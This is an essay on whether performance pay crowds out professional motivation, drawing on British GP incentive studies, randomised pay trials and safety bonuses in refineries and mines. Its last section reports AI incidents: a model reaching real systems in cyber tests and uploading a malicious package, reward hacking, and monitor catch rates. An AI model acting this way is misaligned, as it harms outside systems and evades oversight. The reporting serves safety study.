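McDonald and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of financial incentives on clinical autonomy and internal motivation*, studied 29 staff at two English practices over five months after the scheme began. Both practices introduced more computer templates for collecting data and new ways of monitoring clinicians. Staff came to see one another as "chasers", who were responsible for hitting a target, or as the "chased". Most doctors didn't question the targets or worry about their own autonomy. Nurses were more concerned about changes to their clinical work, though they liked being put in charge of targets for particular diseases. McDonald and colleagues concluded that the payments did not seem to have damaged the doctors' internal motivation.

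Two practices are a small sample, and five months is early. The doctors' incomes had also just risen sharply, which may have coloured what they said about the scheme. The most interesting result is that staff were more discontented in the practice that watched its clinicians more closely, though both were under the same national contract. A summary in NEJM Clinician also identifies monitoring by colleagues as the biggest area of concern. Barkema similarly found that Dutch managers worked fewer hours when their own chief executive controlled them closely, but not when a distant parent company did. However, the two practices may have differed in many other ways, and discontented staff do not necessarily do less for patients.

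Later interviews were more negative. *A pay for performance scheme in primary care* (Khan, Rudoler and colleagues, 2020) combined 18 qualitative studies published between 2008 and 2018. Most described a loss of clinical autonomy and a feeling of being micromanaged. Staff complained that the indicators changed from year to year, often at short notice, and some thought the changes were politically motivated. Earning the maximum became increasingly important, particularly to the doctors who owned the practices. Most participants thought the 2004 changes had harmed continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) and attention to the patient as a whole person. But the monitoring also added to some doctors' sense of self-worth, as Frey would expect when people take a measurement as confirmation that they are good at their job.

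Frey expects motivation to fall when people lose autonomy, but a loss of autonomy isn't itself a fall in motivation. A doctor who resents filling in a template while a patient is talking to her may resent it because she cares about the patient. The interviews also had no comparison group. Medicine changed in many ways between 2004 and 2018, and people asked about the QOF will tend to blame it for what they dislike.

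Observations of appointments give somewhat firmer evidence of what was lost. In routine reviews of patients with long-term conditions, practitioners tended to follow the QOF's biomedical agenda, and patients' own concerns went unheard. The exceptions involved cancer and bereavement, where practitioners let the patient's needs take over. To medical outsiders, at least, these exceptions suggest that practitioners still cared about their patients but that the template took up the time and attention they needed to show it.

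### Care that the framework never paid for

If the QOF weakened doctors' general commitment to good care, the care that earned no points should have worsened. Ho and colleagues report figures from a 2011 study by Tim Doran and colleagues, who followed 19 indicators of care that the scheme never rewarded. One year after the QOF began, the typical indicator was exactly at the level projected from its earlier trend. After three years it was 1.9 percentage points below the projection, and the middle half of the indicators ranged from 5.5 points below to 0.1 above.

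An indicator that was rising before 2004 could fall short of its projected path without declining, simply because it was nearing its maximum, even if no doctor did less than before. The three-year estimate is more susceptible to this problem than the one-year estimate because it extends the old trend further.

If the shortfall was real, diversion explains it at least as well as a loss of motivation does, and diversion seems to be what Ho and colleagues mean by potential "crowding out" of unincentivised care. The median shortfall was 4.3 points in nine simple processes, such as measurements a doctor can take in any consultation, but only 0.2 points in the ten treatment indicators. A doctor short of time might well skip an unpaid measurement and still prescribe the right drug. A doctor who had stopped caring about unpaid work would presumably neglect both, although a prescription is easy to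 continue once started, so a loss of motivation may be slow to show up in treatment.

The delay is the only feature that fits lost motivation slightly better than diverted effort. If practices were diverting effort to the paid targets, care that earned no payment should have suffered from the start, especially in the first year, when they were learning the new system and were probably busiest. Instead, that care fell below its projected trend only later. This is weak evidence, because it comes from 19 indicators in one study and the projection gets less reliable each year.

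Ho and colleagues cite studies in which paying for an activity in one group of patients was associated with more of it in groups where it was unpaid. These activities included recording risk factors and giving advice on quitting smoking. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this is the case where γ is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. For example, a nurse who has set up a system for asking diabetic patients whether they smoke can easily use it to ask everyone else.

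Indicators capture continuity of care badly. In a survey covering the introduction of the scheme, patients reported significantly worse continuity afterwards, but the change was small. It may have come from the way practices reorganised, since many shared the work among more kinds of staff. If so, it would be weak evidence that staff cared less.

### What happened when the payments stopped

Most of the attention has gone to the seemingly dramatic falls in performance after incentives are withdrawn, but ordinary economics predicts a fall when the money stops. If a medical practice does more foot examinations because it is paid for them, it will do fewer when the payments end. Only a fall below the pre-incentive level would suggest that the incentive had left people less willing to do the work than before.

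Factors other than motivation can also affect performance after the payments stop. Kontopantelis and colleagues point out that better performance may depend on extra staff whom the practice hired with the incentive payments. Performance may also stay high because the activity has become routine or because patients have come to expect it.

Their own study found that performance generally held steady after the NHS stopped paying for eight indicators, two in 2006 and six in 2011. They calculated the indicators from the electronic records of 644 practices and nearly 14 million patients. Withdrawing payment had no significant effect on five of the six indicators dropped in 2011. The sixth, cholesterol testing in heart patients, ended up 1.2 percentage points lower than expected, or about 2.6 patients in an average practice.

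But the practices still had a financial reason to do most of this work. For example, although the NHS no longer paid them for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, it still paid them for keeping it under control and counted an unmeasured patient as a failure. The result is therefore weak evidence of what doctors do when no payment depends on a task.

Two of the eight cases are more informative. The NHS stopped paying for flu vaccination of asthma patients in 2006 because new evidence had cast doubt on the benefit. About two-thirds of these patients were not covered by any other vaccination payment, yet the vaccination rate stayed between 78% and 79% for six years. In the other case, the maximum payment for monitoring patients on lithium, a drug for psychiatric illness, dropped from £1,018 to £255 for an average practice, and practices had to meet a higher standard to get it. Monitoring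 nevertheless rose from 91.1% of patients to 92.5%. Neither a price effect nor crowding out would predict this stability, which is probably partly due to habit.

A larger withdrawal of payments came in 2014. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients from 2010 to 2017, comparing 12 indicators that lost their payments with 6 that kept them. Performance on all 12 fell in the first year, while performance on the other 6 changed little. Recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell most, by 62.3 percentage points.

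Doctors probably didn't stop giving advice on that scale. They had to record the advice in the right form to be paid, and when the payment ended they could give the same advice without recording it. Laboratory tests update the record automatically, but the thyroid testing rate for patients with an underactive thyroid still fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7 points. Minchin and colleagues concluded that practices had changed some of the care they gave as well as what they recorded.

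Scotland's abolition of the scheme is the best comparison because it removed nearly all the incentives at once and England didn't follow. Earlier withdrawals had targeted indicators that officials thought had reached a ceiling or mattered less. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones on 16 indicators, from three years before the abolition to three years after. Relative to England, Scottish performance was significantly lower on 12 of the 16 after one year and on 10 after three.

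The size of the fall depended heavily on how the information got into the record. Three years after abolition, the share of patients with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan was 40.2 points lower than it would have been if Scotland had followed England's course. Doctors had claimed the payment for this by ticking a box, without having to show that the plan was any good. Recorded foot screening for diabetics was down 22.8 points, and measures of blood pressure control were down 10 to 19 points. Blood sugar control, which is recorded from laboratory results, fell 2 to 5 points, and there was no significant difference in flu vaccination or in drugs that prevent blood clots. Morales and colleagues concluded that abolition probably had small negative effects on the care patients actually received.

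Nine of the 16 indicators also kept worsening relative to England after the initial drop. If practices had only been responding to lower payments, one might expect most of the change to come at once. The continuing decline is consistent with a slow erosion of professional commitment, but also with the gradual decay of practices' systems for recalling patients once nobody had a reason to maintain them, and the data can't distinguish the two.

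Payment clearly affected behaviour quickly in at least one area. In *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, Matias, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) studied checks on weight, cholesterol and alcohol use for people with serious mental illness. Uptake changed immediately when the NHS removed these checks from the QOF and again when it put them back, which looks like a price effect.

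### Whether the losses exceeded the gains

Ho and colleagues compare the studies of introducing incentives with those of withdrawing them. For three years after each change, the table gives the median difference, in percentage points, between recorded performance and the performance predicted from the earlier trend.

| Type of care | After payment began | After payment ended | Never paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
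| All indicators | +0.7 | −12.8 | −1.9 |
| Simple processes, such as measuring blood pressure | +0.6 | −18.0 | −4.3 |
| Complex processes, such as foot screening | +10.1 | −46.1 | no data |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | −0.7 | −12.7 | no data |
| Treatment and immunisation | +3.2 | −2.8 | −0.2 |

At first reading, the table looks like strong evidence for crowding out. Performance improved almost no more than the existing trend after payments began, and fell a great deal after they ended. Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have reduced doctors' internal motivation to maintain quality. The two columns cover different indicators, but the pattern holds when similar ones are matched. Across 14 groups of similar indicators, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9.

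The two columns are hard to compare because they use different baselines. Care was already improving before 2004, thanks to national guidelines and other programmes, so the gain from the QOF is only what it added to that improvement. Performance was flat by the time the payments ended, so all of any drop counts as a loss.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in the last year before the QOF a practice did some check for 60% of its patients, and that the share had been rising by 5 points a year. If that trend had continued, the share would have been 75% after three years under the QOF. It is actually 76%, so the estimated effect of the payment is 1 point. The share later levels off at 85%, then drops to 75% when the payment stops. That 10-point loss is ten times the estimated gain, yet the share is still 15 points higher than before the QOF.

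The practice in the example has not fallen below its starting point, so it gives no direct sign that motivation was lost. Motivation could still have been lost if the earlier improvement would have carried the practice to 85% without payment, because 75% would then be worse than what the doctors would have done on their own. Nobody knows whether that improvement would have continued, and for indicators already close to 100% it could not have continued for long. The table is therefore compatible with a large loss of motivation or with none.

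Recording adds a further problem, because a high score may overstate the quality of care. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings taken at other times of the year, and were at the payment target. If some of the original gain came from recording rather than better care, part of the later loss was a change in recording too.

### Falling below the starting point

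A few studies report that performance ended up lower than before the incentive. The best known is of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in California that paid its facilities for screening patients for cervical cancer and diabetic eye disease. After Kaiser removed the incentives, screening across 35 facilities fell by about 3.1% a year for eye disease and 1.6% a year for cervical cancer. According to Kontopantelis and colleagues, these losses exceeded the gains made while the incentives were in place.

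A simple price effect can't explain that, because removing a payment should at most return people to what they did before. The fall fits Frey's theory if the payment had replaced some of the staff's own reasons for screening, but there are other possible explanations. Staff may have taken the removal as a sign that screening no longer mattered much. Bénabou and Tirole describe people drawing this kind of inference from the offer of a reward. If Kaiser was still paying for other things, facilities may also have diverted effort to those. When Kaiser paid for cervical screening again in 2006 and 2007, the rate began to recover, so staff were still responding to payment, whether or not their motivation had changed.

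Morales and colleagues describe a similar case in England, where a national payment for screening patients for problem drinking brought no benefit when it began in 2008. When the payment ended in 2015, screening quickly dropped below its 2008 level. Frey's model predicts this pattern when the damage to motivation exactly cancels the price effect and then outlasts the reward. Of all the British results, this one fits crowding out best. But the figures come from medical records, and once the payment ended, practices may have stopped recording screening rather than stopped doing it. Doctors may also have seen other national priorities as more pressing by 2015.

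Morales and colleagues found several studies in which quality didn't fall after incentives ended. In three of them, the payments were only one part of a broader improvement programme. They also cite a trial in five countries that tested training and payment separately as ways to get doctors to screen patients for heavy drinking. Nine months later, only the benefit of training and support had lasted. But the payments ran for only 12 weeks, which left little time for them to form a habit or damage doctors' motivation.

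Health managers in the London borough of Tower Hamlets tried replacing the QOF instead of just ending it. They let practices leave without losing money and join a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices left, and that the change brought a small but statistically significant reduction in performance. The contrast with the large falls in Scotland might mean that doctors keep up their standards when they prefer the scheme they are in. It might also arise because the practices that left had chosen to do so and were still under an incentive.

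Scotland abolished the QOF partly to give doctors more time for their patients. Evidence on whether the care it had never paid for then recovered could settle most of this, but Morales and colleagues had no data on that care. A recovery would have suggested that the scheme had diverted doctors' effort rather than reduced their motivation. The withdrawal studies followed work that had been paid for, where a price effect is bound to interfere with measuring motivation.

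### Randomised pay for nurses and teachers

The QOF was not randomly assigned, so every comparison above depends on a trend or on another country. Two experiments in public services did use random assignment, and each provides evidence on a different way pay could reduce motivation.

In *Performance-Related Pay and the Crowding Out of Motivation in the Public Sector*, Nicola Bellé (2015) varied whether nurses at a local health authority in Italy received performance-based pay for a task, whether others would learn about the reward, and whether the nurses met someone who would benefit from their work. Performance pay had a larger effect when the reward was kept secret than when it was disclosed. This difference was greater among nurses who had met a beneficiary and so had more reason to feel that the work was a good deed. A symbolic reward caused no crowding out.

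These results closely match the image version of Bénabou and Tirole's theory. If everyone knows a nurse is earning a bonus, she can't show by her effort that she is working for the patients. The results fit much less well with the explanation that bonuses reduce motivation by controlling people, since a secret bonus controls her just as much as a public one. The bonus weakens her motive to earn a good reputation, which needn't reduce what she would do unobserved. The experiment measured performance on the rewarded task, so it doesn't show whether she would have done less of anything else.

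The Rwandan experiment separates the effect of pay on who applies from its effect on how hard they work better than any study of doctors. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, first randomised which contract was advertised to new primary school teachers in each local labour market. Some adverts offered a bonus of 100,000 Rwandan francs to the top fifth of teachers in a district, and others offered every teacher a flat 20,000, so the average payment was the same. After hiring, the researchers randomised the contracts again by school, without having announced that they would. As a result, some teachers who had applied for flat pay worked for the bonus, and some who had applied for the bonus worked for flat pay.

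Comparing teachers who had answered different adverts but worked under the same contract gives the effect of selection, and comparing those who had answered the same advert but worked under different contracts gives the effect on effort. By the second year, the bonus had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through effort alone, and by 0.20 with selection included.

The bonus did attract less generous people. In a game where recruits divided money between themselves and pupils, those who had answered the bonus adverts gave less. There is no sign that this selection harmed their pupils, which is the usual worry. Teachers on the bonus contract were also no more likely to leave their jobs.

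This is good evidence against the claim that performance pay in a public service must do harm. It is weaker evidence about unmeasured work, because the researchers designed the bonus to cover most of the job, combining pupils' learning with the teacher's attendance, lesson preparation and conduct in the classroom. If a school paid only for test results, a less generous teacher could more easily neglect everything else. The experiment also lasted two years, which may be too short to show the slow change in a workforce that Besley and Ghatak describe.

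### Pay and who enters public service

Georgellis, Iossa and Tabvuma (2011), in *Crowding Out Intrinsic Motivation in the Public Sector*, used British data that followed the same people over time to study who moved into public jobs. They found that the intrinsic rewards of public work attracted people more than the extrinsic ones. Higher extrinsic rewards made intrinsically motivated people less likely to accept a public job, but only in higher education and the NHS.

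Despite the paper's title, this is a selection effect, since a motivated person who turns down a well-paid hospital job may be just as devoted in a job elsewhere. The rewards were also not tied to indicators, so the study is evidence about the effects of pay levels, not of scoring workers.

The two sectors where the effect appeared employ many professionals with long training and strong norms. That could be a coincidence, since a search across several parts of the public sector will sometimes find an effect in one or two by chance. If it isn't, large rewards change the mix of applicants most in the professions with the most motivation to lose. The mix of recruits in Rwanda shifted in the same direction, though the less generous teachers there did the measured part of the job just as well.

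## Safety bonuses in hazardous industries

Companies that run mines, refineries and oil rigs have mostly paid safety bonuses for the absence of something, usually injuries, whereas British doctors earned points for actions such as bringing a patient's blood pressure under control. This gives the bonus an extra way to go wrong, because workers can lower the injury count by not reporting injuries as well as by preventing them. The count may also have little to do with the worst accidents.

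### Personal and process safety

*Risky Rewards*, by the sociologists Hopkins and Maslen, builds on the distinction between personal safety and process safety, which became prominent after BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005. Personal safety concerns accidents that mainly hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once. *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators*, a 2012 presentation by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, lists training, procedures and protective equipment as the means of preventing personal accidents. Process safety depends instead on factors such as engineering design, sound equipment and the evaluation of hazards, so a company can be good at one kind of safety and bad at the other.

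Injuries are common enough to count. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and a major accident once every 50 years on average. If standards slip until both risks double, injuries rise to 40 a year, an obvious increase. But the chance of a year without a major accident only drops from 98% to 96%, and the refinery would still have an 82% chance of avoiding one for the next five years. In Holmström's terms, the record of major accidents is a very noisy signal of effort.

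This isn't the whole explanation, because companies can count the warning signs. Hopkins and Maslen point out that Texas City had many dangerous gas releases every year, which BP could have included in its bonuses. They partly blame short horizons. Companies judge managers on annual results, and a manager may hold a post for only a couple of years, so he benefits now from saving on maintenance, while the explosion may happen under his successor. Many managers also assumed that attention to small injuries would take care of the large hazards. Hopkins and Maslen say no airline would make the mistake of treating staff injuries as a measure of how safe its aircraft are.

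### What managers said about their bonuses

Hopkins and Maslen examined the bonus schemes of 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They chose the companies to cover a range of arrangements, not at random. Most were large multinationals, and none was a national oil company. Maslen and Hopkins (2014), in *Do incentives work?*, used interviews, observation and company documents to study how much bonuses influenced senior managers' daily decisions. An Australian pipeline research centre paid for part of the work.

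According to Hopkins and Maslen, financial results generally counted for more than safety in these schemes, often overwhelmingly so for top executives. The largest share of a bonus they had seen tied to safety was 30%, for BP's most senior executives in 2012, after the company's two disasters. That share covered leaks and spills as well as injuries.

In *Paying Bonuses for Safety*, Maslen and Hopkins (2014) concluded that bonuses change managers' priorities and behaviour because they appeal to more than self-interest, although they encountered discomfort with the idea that money might influence a safety decision. A company usually sets a bonus after a performance review, so a large one works as a "congratulatory handshake" and a small one as a criticism. In their account, bonuses appeal to managers' desire for approval, their wish for others to see their contribution as valuable, and their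 need to belong.

One company added safety to the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers, although such bonuses had usually gone to people closer to the physical work. Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's review of the book, reports that these managers then made safety a major focus, which had an effect throughout the business. One participant said people believe a finance person who puts safety first, because finance "controls the purse strings". Staff drew an inference like those in Bénabou and Tirole's models, except that this one was encouraging. But the participant was describing what staff believed about the company, and the staff may not have cared more about safety themselves.

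Wanting a superior's approval counts here as extrinsic motivation, because the approval comes from someone else. The study therefore explains how an extrinsic incentive works, but not how it affects a manager's own concern for safety. If approval accounts for much of the effect usually attributed to money, though, a rating with no money attached could redirect managers' attention nearly as well as a bonus. The interviews can't show how much of the effect comes from approval, because managers received the money and the judgement together, and recognition is a more respectable motive to admit to than money.

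Hopkins and Maslen also doubt that laboratory research on rewards applies to company bonuses, since much of it ignores this psychological side. Their doubt seems too sweeping, because the experiments that Deci and colleagues reviewed included rewards for doing well, which also carry a judgement. One company that Hopkins and Maslen studied had abandoned parts of its bonus system under the influence of the writer Daniel Pink, who argues that job satisfaction motivates people more than money. It relied instead on conversations that the chief executive started and managers passed down.

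Staff lower down may experience bonuses differently. Chadwick-Jones (2022), in *Rewarding safety performance*, describes interviews with 48 employees at all levels of a multinational energy company, whose annual bonus depended partly on injuries and releases of hazardous material across the whole company. Nearly all thought this made no tangible difference to safety. Some didn't understand the calculation or felt they had no influence on the result, and some said that keeping people from harm was a value that no incentive could strengthen. Many still wanted safety in the formula because it signalled that safety mattered alongside profit.

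These answers are only weak evidence against crowding out. Staff barely noticed the incentive, so it was unlikely to feel controlling, and the company wasn't a strong test of Frey's theory.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled while staff were restarting a unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The official inquiry, CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traced the disaster to causes throughout the organisation, including what BP measured and rewarded.

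Under the refinery's bonus plan, cost accounted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. Managers' personal contracts did count deaths but included no measure of process safety. The refinery had such measures, including equipment inspections and tests of relief valves, but they did not affect anyone's bonus.

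In July 2004, BP's Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. It had three major accidents and three deaths that year, and annual leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's refining executives considered intervening further but didn't, because injury rates had improved. They also raised the refinery's bonus scores.

Workers still worried about major accidents. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and they reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", the most intense they had seen among the people "closest to the valve". Workers thought managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. The consultants thought this was because injuries counted for or against managers while they held the post, but the results of neglected equipment might not appear until someone else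 had the job. This sounds much more like diverted effort, mostly by managers, than lost motivation among workers.

However, workers can fear an explosion without being willing to act to prevent one. During more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years, the liquid had risen beyond the range of the instrument that measured it, and operators had not reported it. The consultants also found a habit of ticking off safety checks and then forgetting them. Some workers may have stopped caring about the checks. But the site's own business plan said that people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences, and managers often did nothing about the reports they received. The CSB's evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the underreporting.

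A change to the refinery's bonus formula comes close to an experiment. Until 2003, the formula included the share of process-safety follow-up actions that staff completed on time. After the refinery dropped this measure, the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process-safety manager linked the fall to the change. Removing the reward would be expected to lower the share even if intrinsic motivation had not changed. CSB gives no figure from before the measure earned a bonus, so it is unclear whether the share fell below its original level. Pressure to cut costs and frequent changes of leadership could also have contributed.

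The most suggestive evidence of lost motivation comes from an earlier accident at Grangemouth, a BP site in Scotland. CSB quotes Broadribb and colleagues as saying that targets in performance contracts there reinforced short-term cost-cutting. The pressure kept staff from asking the right questions, and "eventually staff stopped asking". They may have stopped caring about the answers, but they may equally have learned that asking achieved nothing, in which case a manager who listened could have got them asking again.

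BP also asked a panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker to review its refineries. Izundu, a trade journalist, quotes the panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. The workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had also focused its national inspections on sites with high injury rates. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the board criticised OSHA for failing to enforce its process-safety standard at plants like Texas City. OSHA's inspectors were not in BP's bonus plan, so easily counted injuries can apparently draw attention away from larger hazards even without a bonus.

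### Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. By then, BP had reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. CSB (2016) found that individual performance plans at BP lacked process-safety measures. It also found that Transocean had recognised the need for such measures but did not tie its bonuses closely enough to process safety and preventing major accidents. Hopkins and Maslen write that BP's bonuses at the time largely rewarded productivity and low costs, and that the safety part depended mostly on injury statistics.

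Transocean did not cooperate with the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). When the CSB announced its early findings, the company said it was pleased that the board had recognised its "ongoing commitment to personal safety", although the dispute was not about personal safety.

The CSB's findings on bonuses concern how the schemes were designed and what they left out. They don't show that a bonus made anyone on the rig care less about blowouts, or that a different bonus would have changed a decision about the well. Managers might have cared as much as ever about major hazards and still spent their time on whatever their performance plans listed.

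### Injuries that nobody reports

Peters and Kosmoski, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describe the institute's assessments of five American underground coal mines between 2009 and 2012. Four of the mines offered their miners money or other rewards if nobody reported an injury over a period such as a month. One miner said that people had broken a leg and a foot during one shift's run of more than 500 supposedly injury-free days. According to the miner, the injured had a day to see a doctor, and those who still couldn't do their jobs came in and sat in the office.

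These bonuses depended on the whole group's performance. In a hypothetical mine where 100 miners each get $200 if nobody reports an injury, a miner who reports a sprained wrist loses $200 and costs his colleagues $19,800 in total. One real mine offered a bonus for moving its longwall equipment (heavy coal-cutting machinery) by a deadline, and an equal bonus for doing it without a lost-time injury. A miner said that if someone reported an injury during the move, "everyone would hate that person". Peters and Kosmoski also see a benefit in group bonuses, because they give miners a reason to look out for one another and correct unsafe conditions.

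A miner who hides a broken foot may care about safety as much as ever, but not want his colleagues to lose their bonus because he reported it. The assessments didn't include a mine that ended its bonus, so they can't show whether miners would then have started reporting their injuries again.

The survey results also can't isolate the effect of the bonus. Only 45.7% of the 1,356 miners surveyed agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns, and only 55.7% believed their concerns were dealt with constructively. People who fear their managers might keep quiet with or without a bonus. All five mines also paid for production, which gave miners another reason not to stop work to report a problem.

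David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said in 2010 that programmes based mainly on injury numbers often discourage reporting, a concern that doesn't depend on whether miners' motives change. He later said that OSHA could support programmes that reward workers for actions such as reporting hazards and near misses or taking part in safety training.

The problem extends beyond coal mines. In another set of interviews that Chadwick-Jones describes, senior leaders at 26 of 27 companies in high-hazard industries mentioned harm from safety incentives, particularly under-reporting. About 85% of the oil and gas companies in the sample linked bonuses to safety results, compared with roughly 20% in aviation and nuclear power. Staff also took time from safety work to reclassify incidents as less serious. Under-reporting makes a company's figures wrong and deprives it of warnings, and the same would apply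 to an AI developer graded on how few incidents it disclosed.

### Awards on a construction site

Employers can also reward workers for safe acts. On a British construction project worth more than £500 million, workers could nominate one another each month for a safe act, and winners received a prize such as a shopping voucher. Teams also got T-shirts for going 100 or 365 days without a lost-time incident. In a survey of 424 workers, 67% agreed that the award scheme encouraged them to work safely, and 65% agreed that it encouraged them to step in when others were working unsafely.

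A researcher who spent more than 1,500 hours on the site over three years heard many complaints about fairness. Some workers suspected that the same team always won. A supervisor who received an award was confused because he had only been doing his job. Managers gave no T-shirts to one 22-person team when only four of its members had been there for the full year. The team award also gave workers a reason to stay silent again, and one adviser said he wouldn't want to be the person who ruined it on day 99. Another recalled a previous job where workers had started a fire to win an award for putting it out.

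The research team concluded that rewards help only when people in the organisation consider the decisions fair. That fits the complaints, but the survey didn't compare workers who thought the scheme was fair with those who didn't. It also asked what workers felt encouraged to do, which may differ from what they did.

About a quarter of the surveyed workers disagreed that the award scheme encouraged them to work safely, and some commented that safe work is mandatory and needs no reward. The survey doesn't show whether these workers found the awards insulting or were already so conscientious that the awards couldn't improve their behavior.

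### Bonuses aimed at major hazards

Maslen and Hopkins don't conclude that companies should stop paying for safety. They argue that if a company uses bonuses to motivate people to meet financial goals, it must also use them for safety, especially the prevention of major accidents. Otherwise the financial bonus pulls attention away, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Hopkins and Maslen suggest four ways to direct bonuses at major hazards:

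1. Delay part of the bonus for several years, so that executives have a stake in the longer term.
2. Develop indicators of how well the company controls catastrophic risk, and pay according to them.
3. Make use of the fact that the activities of most senior managers directly affect major hazards.
4. Recognise and reward people who take initiatives, particularly by reporting problems that could end in disaster.

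Irwin and Colton doubt that companies could make delayed bonuses work. Delay also helps little when accidents are very rare. In the hypothetical refinery above, a manager who let the risk of a major accident double would still have about an 89% chance of getting through a three-year delay without one. Indicators give quicker feedback, but Judith Hackitt, then chair of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, wrote in her endorsement of Hopkins and Maslen's book that hazardous industries still had "a very long way to go" in developing meaningful ones. A bonus for having few leaks could also discourage people from reporting them.

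In *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster*, which is about dams that hold mining waste, Hopkins (2020) argues that bonuses based on injury rates lead people to manage the metric instead of the risk. He proposes incentives that rely less on numbers. Supervisors would judge each production employee's contribution to safety, with the employee making the case at a performance review. The most helpful hazard reports at each site would also receive periodic awards, since paying for every report could bring in many trivial ones.

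He thinks people whose main job is controlling risk should have no financial stake in production, profit or cost reduction. The simplest arrangement is a fixed salary. He cites an independent report on the 2019 collapse of the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, which found that bonuses for staff overseeing dam safety depended almost entirely on financial targets. He also wants these specialists to answer mainly to an executive outside production. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate jobs that are easy to measure from jobs that are not.

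The main advantage of a supervisor's judgement is that it can take in work that no indicator captures. But it puts more weight on the relationship with a direct superior, and Barkema's Dutch managers seemed to respond worst to control within that relationship. Awards for the best hazard report could also raise the same doubts about fairness as the monthly awards on the construction site. Hopkins draws mainly on inquiries and on practice in banking and oil, not on trials comparing bonus schemes.

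The energy company that Chadwick-Jones describes has tried one part of this. It dropped the injury rate from its bonus formula and kept the process-safety measure while it phased the policy out. She gives no figures for incident reports before and after the change. A sharp rise in reported injuries, with no sign that the work had become more dangerous, would suggest that staff had been hiding injuries but were still willing to report them. An unchanged number would be harder to interpret, because staff might have had nothing to hide, might still have been afraid to report, or might have lost the habit.

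## What sustains unmeasured alignment work in AI companies

The argument's first two premises are that no available metric measures much of alignment work, and that people keep doing this work largely out of professional motivation. Outsiders can only partly test these premises, because most of the evidence comes from companies' own accounts of what went wrong and from what staff choose to say in public.

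The most detailed account is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the tests left the connection open. An outside partner had built the tests. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

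### What the indicators catch and what they miss

Scores already cover much alignment work. Researchers have built benchmarks for common failures such as deception and sycophancy, and companies publish a report called a system card with each new model. After the incidents, Anthropic turned the Mythos 5 scenario into a simulated test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test is now a standard part of Anthropic's pre-release checks, so anyone who lowers those figures in a future model can show a measured improvement.

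Following up on odd model behavior is harder to score. In February 2026, a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company took this as a sign of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly) and undid three days of training. The document doesn't specify whether a person or a monitoring tool spotted the notes first.

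A company that doubts its own tests can even end up with worse scores. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The company withdrew its earlier claim. The researchers also tested a monitor, a second model that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for dangerous behaviour. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was hidden.

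Long-range research may not improve a released model for years. Anthropic trained one model on 80 practice tasks that it knew were open to cheating, to see what kind of model would result. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment gave Anthropic a reason to clean up its training tasks, but the people who ran it would have received no credit if they had been judged by the benchmark scores of current products.

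Raising objections is another part of alignment work that is hard to measure. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that teach a model to accept failure when the only way to succeed is to break a rule. Staff found the version without these tasks much more usable. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. Anyone who had argued for keeping the tasks would have had no convincing test result to support them, and the company doesn't say whether anyone did. OpenAI (2026) has published a policy that protects staff who raise concerns. An outside assessor can check that such a policy exists, but would find it much harder to judge whether staff make unwelcome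 objections, or good ones.

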